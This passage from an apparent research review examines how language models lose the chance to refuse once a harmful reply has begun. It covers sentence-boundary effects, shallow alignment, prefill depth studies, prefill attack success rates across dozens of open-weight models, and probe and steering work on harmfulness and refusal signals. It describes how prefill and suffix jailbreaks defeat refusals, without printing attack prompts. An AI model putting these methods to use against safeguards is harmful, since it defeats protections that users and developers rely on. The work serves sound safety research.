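In the workshop paper, Kim and colleagues found these neurons mainly at the token just before the punctuation mark, with the strongest correlations in the last layers. A model settles on its next token in those layers, so many of these neurons may simply help it write a full stop.

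To find continuation neurons, the researchers compared the model under an instruction to keep its sentence going and an instruction to stop immediately if it detected a harmful request. They took the neurons that were highly active near sentence ends under the first instruction and removed those that were also highly active there under the second. Less than 1% of the neurons they examined remained.

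They then steered both groups by multiplying the neurons' activations by 0.25, 2 or 4 while the model wrote. Doubling the activity of the termination neurons produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers than cutting it to a quarter. Strengthening the continuation neurons made harmful answers more common. On the face of it, the mechanism for ending sentences affects whether a model refuses.

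But when the termination neurons were steered to four times their normal activity, the model refused less often again and drifted into unrelated text. The researchers also acknowledge in the workshop paper that their interventions never produced a truly abrupt refusal. If the model could end its sentence sooner but still not stop partway through one, steering had shortened the delay without removing it.

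It is also doubtful that the continuation neurons are specific to continuing. In the workshop paper's sample outputs from a Qwen model, the text before the first sentence end grew from 25 characters to 66 as the researchers raised the activity of these neurons from a quarter of normal to four times normal. When they did the same with the opposite group, the neurons active only under the instruction to stop, the text grew from 25 characters to 69. These are single examples, but the two groups should have had opposite effects on sentence length and instead had nearly the same effect.

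One likely reason is that the instruction to stop mentioned harmful requests and the instruction to keep going did not, so neurons that respond differently to the two may be related to harm or refusal as much as to sentence ends. A test on XSTest also suggests this. When Kim and colleagues strengthened the continuation neurons, the model refused fewer harmful requests and also fewer harmless ones. They conclude that these neurons broadly suppress refusal. If so, strengthening them would reduce refusals regardless of where sentences end, and the experiment adds little evidence about timing.

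They report no control with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, but they did check whether general ability suffered. At the strongest setting, Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 0.428 to 0.355. Gemma's score hardly changed, but it started at 0.242, about what guessing among four options would give, so it had no room to fall.

### Attack text that puts off the full stop

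Attacks that add text to a harmful request provide a different kind of evidence. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) observed that successful additions had most of their effect in one long opening clause and delayed punctuation. They suggest that a full stop gives the model another chance to refuse.

They based this on a measure of how much more strongly a harmful context favours each next token than a neutral one does, in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Averaged over 50 harmful requests, the measure fell sharply at boundaries, by 4.9 logits in Llama 3.2 1B and 9.5 in Qwen2.5 0.5B, then recovered in the next clause, forming a sawtooth pattern along the text.

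A fall like this could come from ordinary language, because what follows a full stop is less predictable than what follows "by means of", whatever the topic. Li and Liu therefore repeated the test with two separate models that score text. One was trained on examples labelled for safety to estimate how harmful a text is. Its estimate tended to rise at boundaries and fall slightly in mid-clause, a difference of 1.0. The other scored general quality, including helpfulness, and its scores showed no pattern at boundaries. They conclude that the effect comes from safety training and not merely from fluency.

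This comparison is the closest the literature on boundaries has to a proper baseline, but it is only a partial one. The text was part of the user's message, so the comparison can't show what happens when a model ends a sentence of its own. The scoring models also never had to refuse anything. The evidence is weaker than the p-value of about $10^{-23}$ suggests. The test used 1,850 measurements, which is 50 requests times 37 token positions in an added text about 38 tokens long. If the added text was the same each time, the "boundaries" are the same few punctuation marks measured 50 times, and a different text might have given a different result.

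### What would show a safety-specific effect?

After a full stop, a writer can take the text in almost any direction, and models seem to represent this in ordinary text too. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues a language model's internal features, several of which respond to sentence-ending punctuation. One is especially active when the next sentence opens with a transition such as "In addition" or "Though". These findings don't concern safety, so if refusals cluster after full stops, it may only be because changes of direction in general do.

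To tell the two apart, one could compare refusals with harmless changes of direction. Let $r_b$ be the chance that a refusal begins at a token just after a boundary, given that none has begun yet, and $r_m$ the same chance at a token in mid-sentence. Let $c_b$ and $c_m$ be the corresponding chances for a harmless correction, such as a model putting right its own claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The quantity of interest is

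$$S = \frac{r_b / r_m}{c_b / c_m}.$$

If refusals begin at 10% of the tokens just after a boundary and 0.1% of those in mid-sentence, they are a hundred times as likely at a boundary. Grammar would explain this whole pattern if the model also corrected harmless errors a hundred times as often at boundaries, for example at 5% of boundary tokens and 0.05% of the others. $S$ would then equal 1. A value well above 1 would mean that boundaries raise the rate of refusals by a larger factor than the rate of other corrections.

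No study has yet reported all four numbers for the same model. Kim and colleagues' data could supply $r_b$ and $r_m$ if someone marked every sentence end in the replies, not just the one that completes the user's sentence. The other two numbers, for harmless replies, would require new replies with planted errors, ideally matched to the harmful ones for sentence length and for how certain the model is that something is wrong.

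Kwon used a base model as another kind of baseline to study why a prefill holds a model to a harmful answer. Preventing the first tokens of the reply from attending to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24% in the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The same change cut harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base version, which had no refusals to restore. Most of the prefill's hold was therefore ordinary continuation of the text, although the chat result alone could easily have been mistaken for the recovery of a safety mechanism. A small part did depend on safety training, since refusal words received about eight times as large a share of the freed probability in the chat model as in the base model.

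The same comparison between base and chat models could be made at sentence boundaries. If a base model's probabilities shift away from the harmful topic after a full stop about as much as a chat model's do, the opportunity to change course comes from the structure of language, and safety training only determines what the model says next. The base version of Llama in the workshop study rarely refused, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody measured whether it changed the subject.

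An unfinished sentence delays a refusal whether the cause is grammar or safety training, so an attacker does not need to know which it is. The cause matters more to anyone trying to prevent the delay. If it is grammar, strengthening the refusal signal at full stops would do little about the words before them.

### Commas, lists, code and other languages

Nearly all the evidence concerns the ends of sentences, which Kim and colleagues count only as full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. They also included requests that end in a comma with no lead-in, but the 75.1% for XSTest combines these with the nine lead-ins. The only evidence on commas within a reply comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effect depended on what the comma separated.

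Kim and colleagues' definition of a sentence works poorly for lists, whose items often end in a line break without a full stop. Under their rule, a ten-item list without full stops would be one sentence, and a refusal after the second item would count as coming in the middle of it. If the items are numbered, a full stop after each numeral could count as a sentence end before the item has begun. Decimal points cause similar trouble, perhaps for models as well as researchers, since one of the full-stop features in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* is also active on the digit after a decimal point.

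Code is a more serious gap, since malware was one of the seven categories. In many programming languages, a full stop joins two names, and a statement ends at a semicolon or a line break. A model halfway through a program can't write a refusal without breaking the code, unless it puts the refusal in a comment. It might therefore wait to refuse until the whole block is finished, which could take hundreds of tokens, or it might treat each line as a chance to stop. Neither study measured which of these happens.

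All the example questions are in English. Chinese and Japanese have their own full stop, which a search for the English one would miss, and Thai writers usually separate sentences with a space instead of a punctuation mark. Thai would make a good test because it separates the end of the grammatical unit from the token that marks it, which nearly always coincide in English. If models delay a refusal until the grammatical unit ends, refusals in Thai should still cluster at the ends of sentences, but the cluster should be much weaker if models depend on having just written a full stop.

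## How does refusal change as a harmful reply gets longer?

In most models tested, refusals largely disappear within the first few dozen tokens of a harmful reply and do not return as the reply gets longer. Researchers measure this by supplying more and more of a harmful answer as a prefill and checking whether the model still refuses. By contrast, a model with a 30% chance of refusing at the end of each sentence would continue a harmful reply past ten sentences less than 3% of the time.

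### Shallow alignment

The usual explanation comes from Qi and colleagues, who introduced the term shallow alignment for safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. To see how training could have this result, take a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ and split its probability at the first token, $h_1$:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

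Developers want the product of the two probabilities to be close to zero, and training can achieve that by shrinking either one. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first probability is 0 and the second is 1. The model never begins the harmful answer itself, so it passes any test that only sends it harmful requests, but anyone who supplies the first token is certain to get the rest.

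To find out how close real models come to this, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with the base models behind them. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests. The chat model and the base model then read the same answers, and at each position $k$ the researchers measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

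$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence is zero if the two models make the same prediction. It grows as the chat model puts more probability on tokens that the base model thinks unlikely.

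Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. Thirty tokens into the harmful answer, the next word might be "the" or "a". If the chat model gives these 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.005, which is about 350 times smaller.

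The real curves for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B had roughly this shape, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same concentration in early positions and look for its cause in training dynamics.

The curve is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. As Qi and colleagues point out, the divergence measures how much the two models differ, not in which direction. In the example, swapping their first-token probabilities still gives 1.76, even though the chat model would then prefer "Sure". Part of the early peak may also be unrelated to safety, since a base model has never learned to open a reply the way an assistant does. Plotting the same curve for harmless requests would show how large that part is.

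Averaging by position could also hide an effect of sentence endings, because sentences end at different positions in different answers. If sentences were twenty tokens long and the divergence was 2 just after each one and zero elsewhere, the average would be 0.1 at every position.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. With a standard training method, average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 on the study's scale, and a different training order raised it to 9.0. Standard training therefore seems to provide some protection deeper in the reply, though much less than is possible.

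Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments give better evidence that the opening matters. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 100 harmful examples. After six updates, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions had changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. The final rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. In normal use, then, most of this model's safety depended on its first five tokens. The model wrote its own openings in these tests, so they don't show how it would continue from a harmful opening supplied to it.

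### Refusal by prefill depth

Qi and colleagues tested this directly by prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first tokens of the harmful answers. GPT-4 judged the results. The attack success rate was zero without a prefill, 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Nearly three quarters of the total rise came from the first five tokens, and going from twenty to forty changed the rate by less than the variation between runs.

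Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 2,500 tokens and to newer models. Their harmful answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, long enough to cut at almost any depth. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in many models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. At 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues regard as more deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of requests at 100 tokens and between about 0% and 15% at greater depths.

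More recent small models behave similarly. Yang and colleagues tested three of them with no prefill, a short fixed prefill and a 500-token prefill. They let each model write up to 512 new tokens and used a classifier to decide whether the new text was harmful. The table shows the attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
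|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

The pattern was the same on two other test sets. In every case the short prefill accounted for most of the rise, though the deeper prefill still made a difference, especially for Llama.

The responses behind the early part of Zhang and colleagues' curve contain very little harmful text, so that part is weak evidence of what happens as harmful text accumulates. In the examples they print, the answer opens with a long paragraph that promises a thorough guide and restates the request, and a cut at 25 tokens falls inside that paragraph. Even at 100 to 200 tokens, they describe the harmful content as generic or placeholder material.

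Refusals therefore fall most steeply after the model appears to have agreed to help but before it appears to have given any help. This fits the shallow-alignment account well. It also means that a model checking its own text for dangerous instructions would have found almost none when it stopped refusing. By 500 tokens the text usually contains many more, but refusals do not recover.

### Fifty open-weight models

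The content of the supplied text can matter more than its length. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models from six providers. On average across six large recent models, a generic statement of agreement succeeded for 19.6% of requests, agreement that named the topic of the request for 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening for 73.7%. Openings that scrambled the text did badly. The researchers did not vary length systematically, and they list length and structure as subjects for future work.

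These rates can overstate how often a single version of an opening works. The researchers wrote five versions of each kind of opening for each of 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a kind of opening as successful on a request if any of its five versions succeeded. If each version worked 30% of the time independently, the success rate would be 83%. However, the two judges saw only what the model wrote after the prefill, so harmful material in the supplied text could not raise the score.

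The success rate with the best single kind of opening for each model ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7 to over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS. With all 23 kinds available, it was close to 100% for nearly every model. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%.

Several of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. For most of those, the prefill came at the start of the reasoning, and harmful reasoning counted as a success even if the model then refused in its final answer. Only the results for Qwen3-Next Instruct, and for GPT-OSS with its reasoning left empty, apply to ordinary replies, and both success rates are above 90%.

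Repeated attempts also account for some of the attack's success. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill, the same number of attempts as in the full attack, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

Larger models were no safer. Attack success rates were similar at every size within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, and in one family of Qwen reasoning models, attacks succeeded more often on the larger ones. But this comparison let the attacker use all 23 kinds of opening, which put success rates for most models so close to 100% that a benefit of size would have been hard to see.

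Larger models may recover slightly more often from a weaker attack that uses a single bad opening. Kwon gave several models the same short affirmative opening. Qwen2.5 still refused 3% of harmful requests at 1.5 billion parameters, 5% at 3 billion and 24% at 7 billion. Microsoft's Phi-3 refused none at 3.8 billion and 15% at 14 billion. This difference helps little against an attacker who can try a hundred openings.

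Kwon's results on generic agreement also differ from those of Struppek and colleagues. Kwon's six short affirmative openings, which varied in length and phrasing, cut refusals by Qwen2.5 1.5B from 100% to between 0% and 37%, with most at 7% or below. The larger, newer models that Struppek and colleagues tested gave strong help much less often after generic agreement, even with five attempts. Scoring could explain some of the gap, because a reply can lack a refusal phrase without being very helpful to an attacker. Newer models may also have learned to resist the most familiar openings.

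### What the depth curves leave out

Zhang and colleagues' search stopped after 50 new tokens, so a model that first refused at the sixtieth token would count as never having refused. Yang and colleagues used a classifier that evaluates the new text as a whole, so it could easily count a late refusal as a successful attack.

A phrase search can also miss a refusal in unusual wording, or a reply that drifts into something harmless. This does not seem to explain the low rates, at least for short prefills. Kwon examined the replies in which a phrase search had found no refusal and judged 94% of them to be coherent harmful content, though only for one small model.

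If sentences are about twenty tokens long, the 50-token window contains two or three sentence ends on average. A model that refuses less than 10% of the time over the window therefore refuses at fewer than about 4% of the sentence ends it passes. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an 83% probability of changing course at the full stop after its list of ingredients.

The end of a sentence may make a refusal easier, but it is not enough to produce one after the model has committed to a harmful opening. Harmful replies from GPT-OSS averaged 1,754 tokens when Struppek and colleagues left its reasoning empty, and Zhang and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4 continue for more than 4,000 tokens in some cases. These replies continued past dozens of sentence endings.

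The low rates are harder to reconcile with the workshop study of unfinished questions, in which Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B corrected most of their harmful openings. In that study, the models had written the harmful text themselves, usually only a sentence, and had not begun by promising a complete guide. The researchers also counted refusals anywhere in the reply. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and no experiment has separated them.

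The refusal rate measured at a given length depends partly on who wrote the harmful text. When a model writes a harmful reply itself, the requests that reach token 100 without a refusal are the ones it was least inclined to refuse. A prefill, which supplies the start of the reply, takes every request to token 100, including those the model would have refused immediately. A prefill curve should therefore overstate how often a model would stop at that depth in its own replies. But the supplied text may also be more fluently harmful or more insistent than anything the model would have written, which would lower the rate.

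Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, studied replies that models wrote entirely themselves. They used three kinds of prompt attack on four open-weight models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination, giving 720 replies. At each token they computed a margin,

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t),$$

the average score the model gave to words typical of compliance minus the average for words typical of refusal. A negative margin means that refusal words are ahead.

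The average margin over the first five tokens of a reply correctly ranked a successful attack against a failed one 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In 40.0% of failed attacks, the margin favoured compliance before the reply began but favoured refusal on average during the reply. The same shift occurred in 7.7% of successful attacks.

This suggests that the opening matters in a model's own replies too. It doesn't show that the first five tokens decide the outcome, because a request the model finds clearly harmful could both lower the margin early and lead to a refusal later. Not every one of those reversals is a mid-response correction, because a reply can open with a refusal even when the margin starts slightly positive.

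In one example from Mistral, refusal words first overtook compliance words (a negative margin) at token 5 in a failed attack and at token 42 in a successful attack on the same request. The reply to the successful attack still ended up harmful.

### Cuts at boundaries and inside clauses

The depth studies cut harmful answers after a fixed number of tokens, so some cuts come just after a full stop and others in the middle of a phrase. Averaging the results hides any difference between the two kinds of cut.

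No published study seems to compare prefills that stop at a boundary with prefills that stop inside a clause. Among prefill studies, *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence for open-weight models, comes closest. It tests two forms of prefill, one that ends with a colon and a line break and one that turns the request into a heading. But it reports only their average, and neither form stops inside a clause. Kim and colleagues use unfinished questions that do stop inside a clause, but the user writes them, so they are not prefills.

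The comparison would be simple to run with existing data. Researchers could make two shortened copies of each harmful answer, one ending just after a full stop and the other about five tokens into the next sentence. They would then count refusals at the first token the model generates and over the next hundred.

If sentence ends matter, replies cut at the end of a sentence should produce more immediate refusals than replies cut mid-sentence, and the difference should disappear once the model finishes the interrupted sentence. If only the opening of the reply matters, both cuts should produce few refusals, in about equal numbers. Repeating the test at 10, 100 and 500 tokens would also show whether sentence ends lose their effect as the reply gets longer. If they do, that could explain why models correct themselves in short replies but almost never in long ones.

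### Prefill on hosted models

On a hosted service, the provider decides whether a caller may write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefill. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Claude's interface allowed this and that attackers could exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, prefill was not available with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering.

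Since Anthropic withdrew prefill with Claude 4.6, a conversation that ends with the model's turn produces an error. The error message, quoted in a developer's June 2026 forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, is "The conversation must end with a user message." According to Agno, the restriction also applies to Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and Agno's software now automatically adds a user message to such conversations. Not every company has withdrawn prefill. Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported it.

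Removing prefill blocks the simplest attack, but it doesn't change how the model would continue after a harmful opening. It also makes this behavior harder for outsiders to measure. The depth curve for Claude Sonnet 4 describes a model from May 2025, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude 4.6 or later through the public interface.

Attackers can still try to make a model write the bad opening itself. Many automated attacks search for text that, when added to the request, makes the model begin by agreeing. Qi and colleagues used one of these on Llama-2-7B-Chat and got harmful answers to 36.5% of their 330 requests. Changing only the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens worked for 54.9%.

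## If the model still registers the harm, why does it keep writing?

Most of the evidence suggests that a model that continues a harmful reply still registers the harm but doesn't act on it. However, the harmfulness signal is weaker at an ordinary word in mid-reply than at the start of the model's turn, which may be part of the reason the model keeps writing.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

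Researchers usually represent each signal as a direction in the space of a model's internal states. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction by averaging a model's states at the last token of many harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. They took the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, it was only about 0.1, so a state can move far along one and hardly at all along the other.

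Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so you can't tell them apart by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues distinguished them by asking the model whether a request could cause harm. They also subtracted the harmfulness direction from a request about making a bomb, and the model's answer changed from yes to no.

It is less clear that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse. A reader of the online summary by Zhao and colleagues pointed out that a model steered along it in this test still answered "No", which is an answer, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words that carry a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses a related shortcut to measure refusal quickly, adding up the probabilities of the tokens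 that usually begin one, such as "I". If the refusal signal is mostly a tendency to write such words, it is less surprising that a model can represent a request as harmful without producing that signal.

Some jailbreaks exploit this gap. The refusal signal was low across the jailbreak prompts that Zhao and colleagues tested, but for some types the harmfulness signal stayed high. In Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. These measurements all come from the prompt, so they can't show what happens to the signal once the model starts replying.

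### Both signals along a prefill

Yang and colleagues followed both signals token by token, from the assistant header through a prefill and into the model's own text. They used the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that shows which words a state in the middle of a model makes more likely.

A model computes its next-token probabilities from the state in its last layer. A state in a middle layer is not yet in that form, because the later layers still have to transform it. The lens replaces those layers with a single matrix, $J_\ell$, which records how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer on average, both at the same token and at later ones:

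$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(J_\ell \, h)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the state at layer $\ell$, Norm rescales it, $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because $J_\ell$ is an average over ordinary text, the lens shows what a state usually leads to, which may differ from its effect in a particular reply.

Yang and colleagues used the matrix in the other direction, to find which states favour refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" and which favour words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They then measured how closely each state in a reply matched these two groups. As a baseline, they took the same measurements on 500 harmless prompts and their replies. A score of 0 is the harmless average, and 2 is two standard deviations above it.

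Both scores fell as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal score had dropped to the harmless average, but the harmfulness score was still above average and remained detectable in the text the model went on to write. The researchers call this pattern refusal-state erosion. When an attack failed, the refusal score recovered more strongly during the model's own writing.

Erosion alone describes the behavior more than it explains it, because the refusal score measures how inclined the model is to write words like "sorry", and a low score comes close to restating that the model is about to continue. To test whether the lost signal mattered, Yang and colleagues added it back wherever it had fallen too low, both during the prefill and afterwards. As a control, they applied the same rule along random directions. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT after a 500-token prefill.

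| Model | No change | Random directions | Refusal signal restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 80.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 53.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, restoring refusal worked far better than a disturbance in a random direction. In Gemma, random directions worked just as well, so that result is little evidence about refusal. The finding does not depend on the lens. The researchers also computed a refusal direction without it, by comparing average states for harmful and harmless requests, and this direction brought the same four rates down to between 1.6% and 17.9%.

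*HARC* reports a different pattern for jailbreaks that alter only the prompt. It compares three attacks, which ask the model to play a persona, reword the request, or hide it in code. While the model was reading the prompt, the persona attack suppressed only the refusal signal, rewording suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and the code attack suppressed both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harmfulness signal was strong for the persona and rewording attacks and returned more weakly for code. A model can therefore miss the harm in a request but register it from its own words, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did after it wrote "To make a bomb".

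But the refusal signal also returned under the persona and rewording attacks, and the replies were still harmful. According to *HARC*, the signal came too late to redirect a reply that the model had already committed to. This is plausible, but the measurements show only that the signal and the harmful text occurred together. They also show each attack at the token where its signal was strongest, so a signal that spiked for one or two tokens would look strong even if it was too brief to change anything.

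### What the assistant header reveals

Zhang and colleagues' probes were over 99.5% accurate at an inserted assistant header but much less accurate at the last written token. This gap is unexpected if the harmfulness signal persists through a reply, because a probe should then find it at any token. The researchers collected 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations for training and took readings at both places every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into each reply. The header gave the better reading in every model family and at every layer.

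In Llama 3.1 8B, header states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt and moved apart as the reply got longer, while the states at the last written token became more mixed.

This can be consistent with the finding that harmfulness stays detectable throughout a prefill, because the two studies test different things. Yang and colleagues compare a harmful reply's score with the harmless average, while Zhang and colleagues test whether a single token is enough to classify the reply. Suppose that scores at harmful tokens are one standard deviation higher on average than scores at harmless tokens, with the same spread. The difference would be obvious in an average over many replies, but the best cut-off for a single token would classify only 69% of tokens correctly. Averaging 25 independent readings would raise this to over 99%, though the real gain would be smaller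 because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

The studies agree that the signal at ordinary tokens gets weaker as the harmful text gets longer. A header inserted at the same place gives a clearer reading, presumably because the model can draw on all the harmful text before the header.

A similar problem occurs in prompts. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines jailbreak prompts missed by probes that read only the final token. For Llama 3.1 8B, 87 of the 250 missed prompts contained the original harmful request word for word. The probe scored close to 1 somewhere within that request but only about 0.17 at the end of the prompt. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the score at the end stayed above 0.9. Later text can therefore make a final-token probe miss harm that the model registered earlier and can still attend to.

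The header may be special because models learn to refuse there. In safety training, refusals nearly always begin right after it. Zhao and colleagues observed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the control tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggests that those tokens help turn a harmfulness signal into a refusal. No comparable token normally appears in the middle of a reply. If the model depends on such a token to act on the harm, it will keep writing even when its earlier states still represent the harm.

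The probes at the header may also be partly detecting refusal. States at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and a probe trained to separate harmful from harmless replies could use that. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in a DeepSeek model the probe still identified nearly all harmful replies, even though inserting a header brought back refusals less reliably than in most other models.

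Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting other tokens, including a line break, into replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe gave a much clearer reading on tokens from the header than on the line break. This is limited evidence against the idea that the model assesses what it has written at the end of each line or sentence, because the line break should then have come closer to the header tokens. The researchers did not report results for a full stop, and the comparison measures what a probe can read, not whether the model refuses.

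### Restoring the signal in the first few tokens

Kwon notes that a model computes its states for the request before it reads the prefill, and later tokens can't change them. A prefill therefore can't erase the harmfulness signal in those states, whatever it does to the reply. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The average harmfulness probe score was 0.975 for requests the model answered with the prefill and 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without it, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

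The harmfulness signal still had some influence when a weaker prefill put less pressure on the model to comply. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and was somewhat more likely to refuse those with a stronger signal. In pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the stronger signal 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, where chance would give 50%. Neither a request's length nor its number of alarming words predicted refusal better than chance. So a strong prefill outweighed the signal rather than simply disconnecting it from the model's behavior.

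To find out where a stronger signal would help, Kwon added the harmfulness direction to the model's states over a window made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens. This brought refusals back to 41%. Adding it over only the first half of the window, which covers the prefill and about seven generated tokens, worked just as well, at 42%. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the start of the reply restored 9%.

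Some of this effect comes from simply disturbing the model. In a closely related run, the harmfulness direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average. The difference shows that the choice of direction also mattered.

The first half of the window includes the prefill itself, and the signal had to be stronger during the prefill to have much effect. When Kwon added the direction only to tokens the model had generated, refusals rose to no more than 3%. Strengthening the signal restored 86% of refusals after a one-word prefill, but only 6% to 12% after a longer one that committed the model to a detailed guide.

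A different intervention did work on generated text. Kwon took the average difference between the model's states when refusing and when complying, and added it to the states at the early generated tokens in attacks on new requests. Refusals rose to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size. In the 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-3, the figures were 69% and 2%. Refusals of harmless requests with the same kind of prefill rose only from 12% to 18%.

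Adding the harmfulness signal at these tokens had almost no effect, while adding the state that goes with refusing had a large one. This matches the erosion result, in which refusal was the signal that had disappeared. But the added state comes from a model that is already writing a refusal, so here too it may work mainly by pushing the model towards refusal words.

### Ordinary continuation

The prefill might keep the model answering by disabling a safety mechanism, or simply because language models continue the text in front of them. Kwon's attention test favours the second explanation, because it gave a similar result in a base model, which has no safety training to disable. Blocking the early reply's attention to the prefill cut harmful content by more than half. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or blocking attention to the prefill later in the window,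 had no effect. In the base model, which has 7 billion parameters, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%.

The prefill could act through the model's artificial neurons as well as through attention, so Kwon tested them too. Removing the prefill's influence on these neurons early in the reply lowered the probability of continuing the harmful answer by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, but did not noticeably raise the probability of a refusal in either. The small part of the prefill's effect that depends on safety training therefore does not seem to pass through these neurons.

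If this is right, the model keeps writing a harmful answer for much the same reason it keeps writing a recipe. The text it has already written makes similar text likely to follow, and the harmfulness signal in the request is too weak to outweigh that.

The evidence is limited, since Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, where the prefill was less effective, blocking attention to the prefill did not clearly restore more refusals, though it did reduce harmful content. In the main tests, the models always chose the most probable token. When they chose with some randomness, the share of refusals that the harmfulness direction restored fell from 50% to 21%.

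The window also covers only a couple of dozen tokens, 18 of them written by the model, so the results don't show what sustains a reply after 500 tokens. The first half has only about seven generated tokens, so many replies would not have finished a sentence by then, and the difference between the halves can't show whether sentence ends matter.

### Attention heads that favour continuing

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push it to continue or to refuse. They studied an attack that takes a phrase inviting the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's message to just after it, where it acts much like a prefill. Within each layer, attention is divided into units called heads. The researchers copied the activity of one head at a time between a run in which the model refused and a run in which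 the attack succeeded, and found a small number of heads that strongly affected the output. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were mostly in the middle and late layers.

They then switched off these heads one by one. They called a head a safety head if more attacks succeeded without it, and a continuation head if fewer did. To check the labels, they multiplied the activity of three heads of each kind by five. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on three sets of harmful requests.

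| Test set | No change | Safety heads strengthened | Continuation heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

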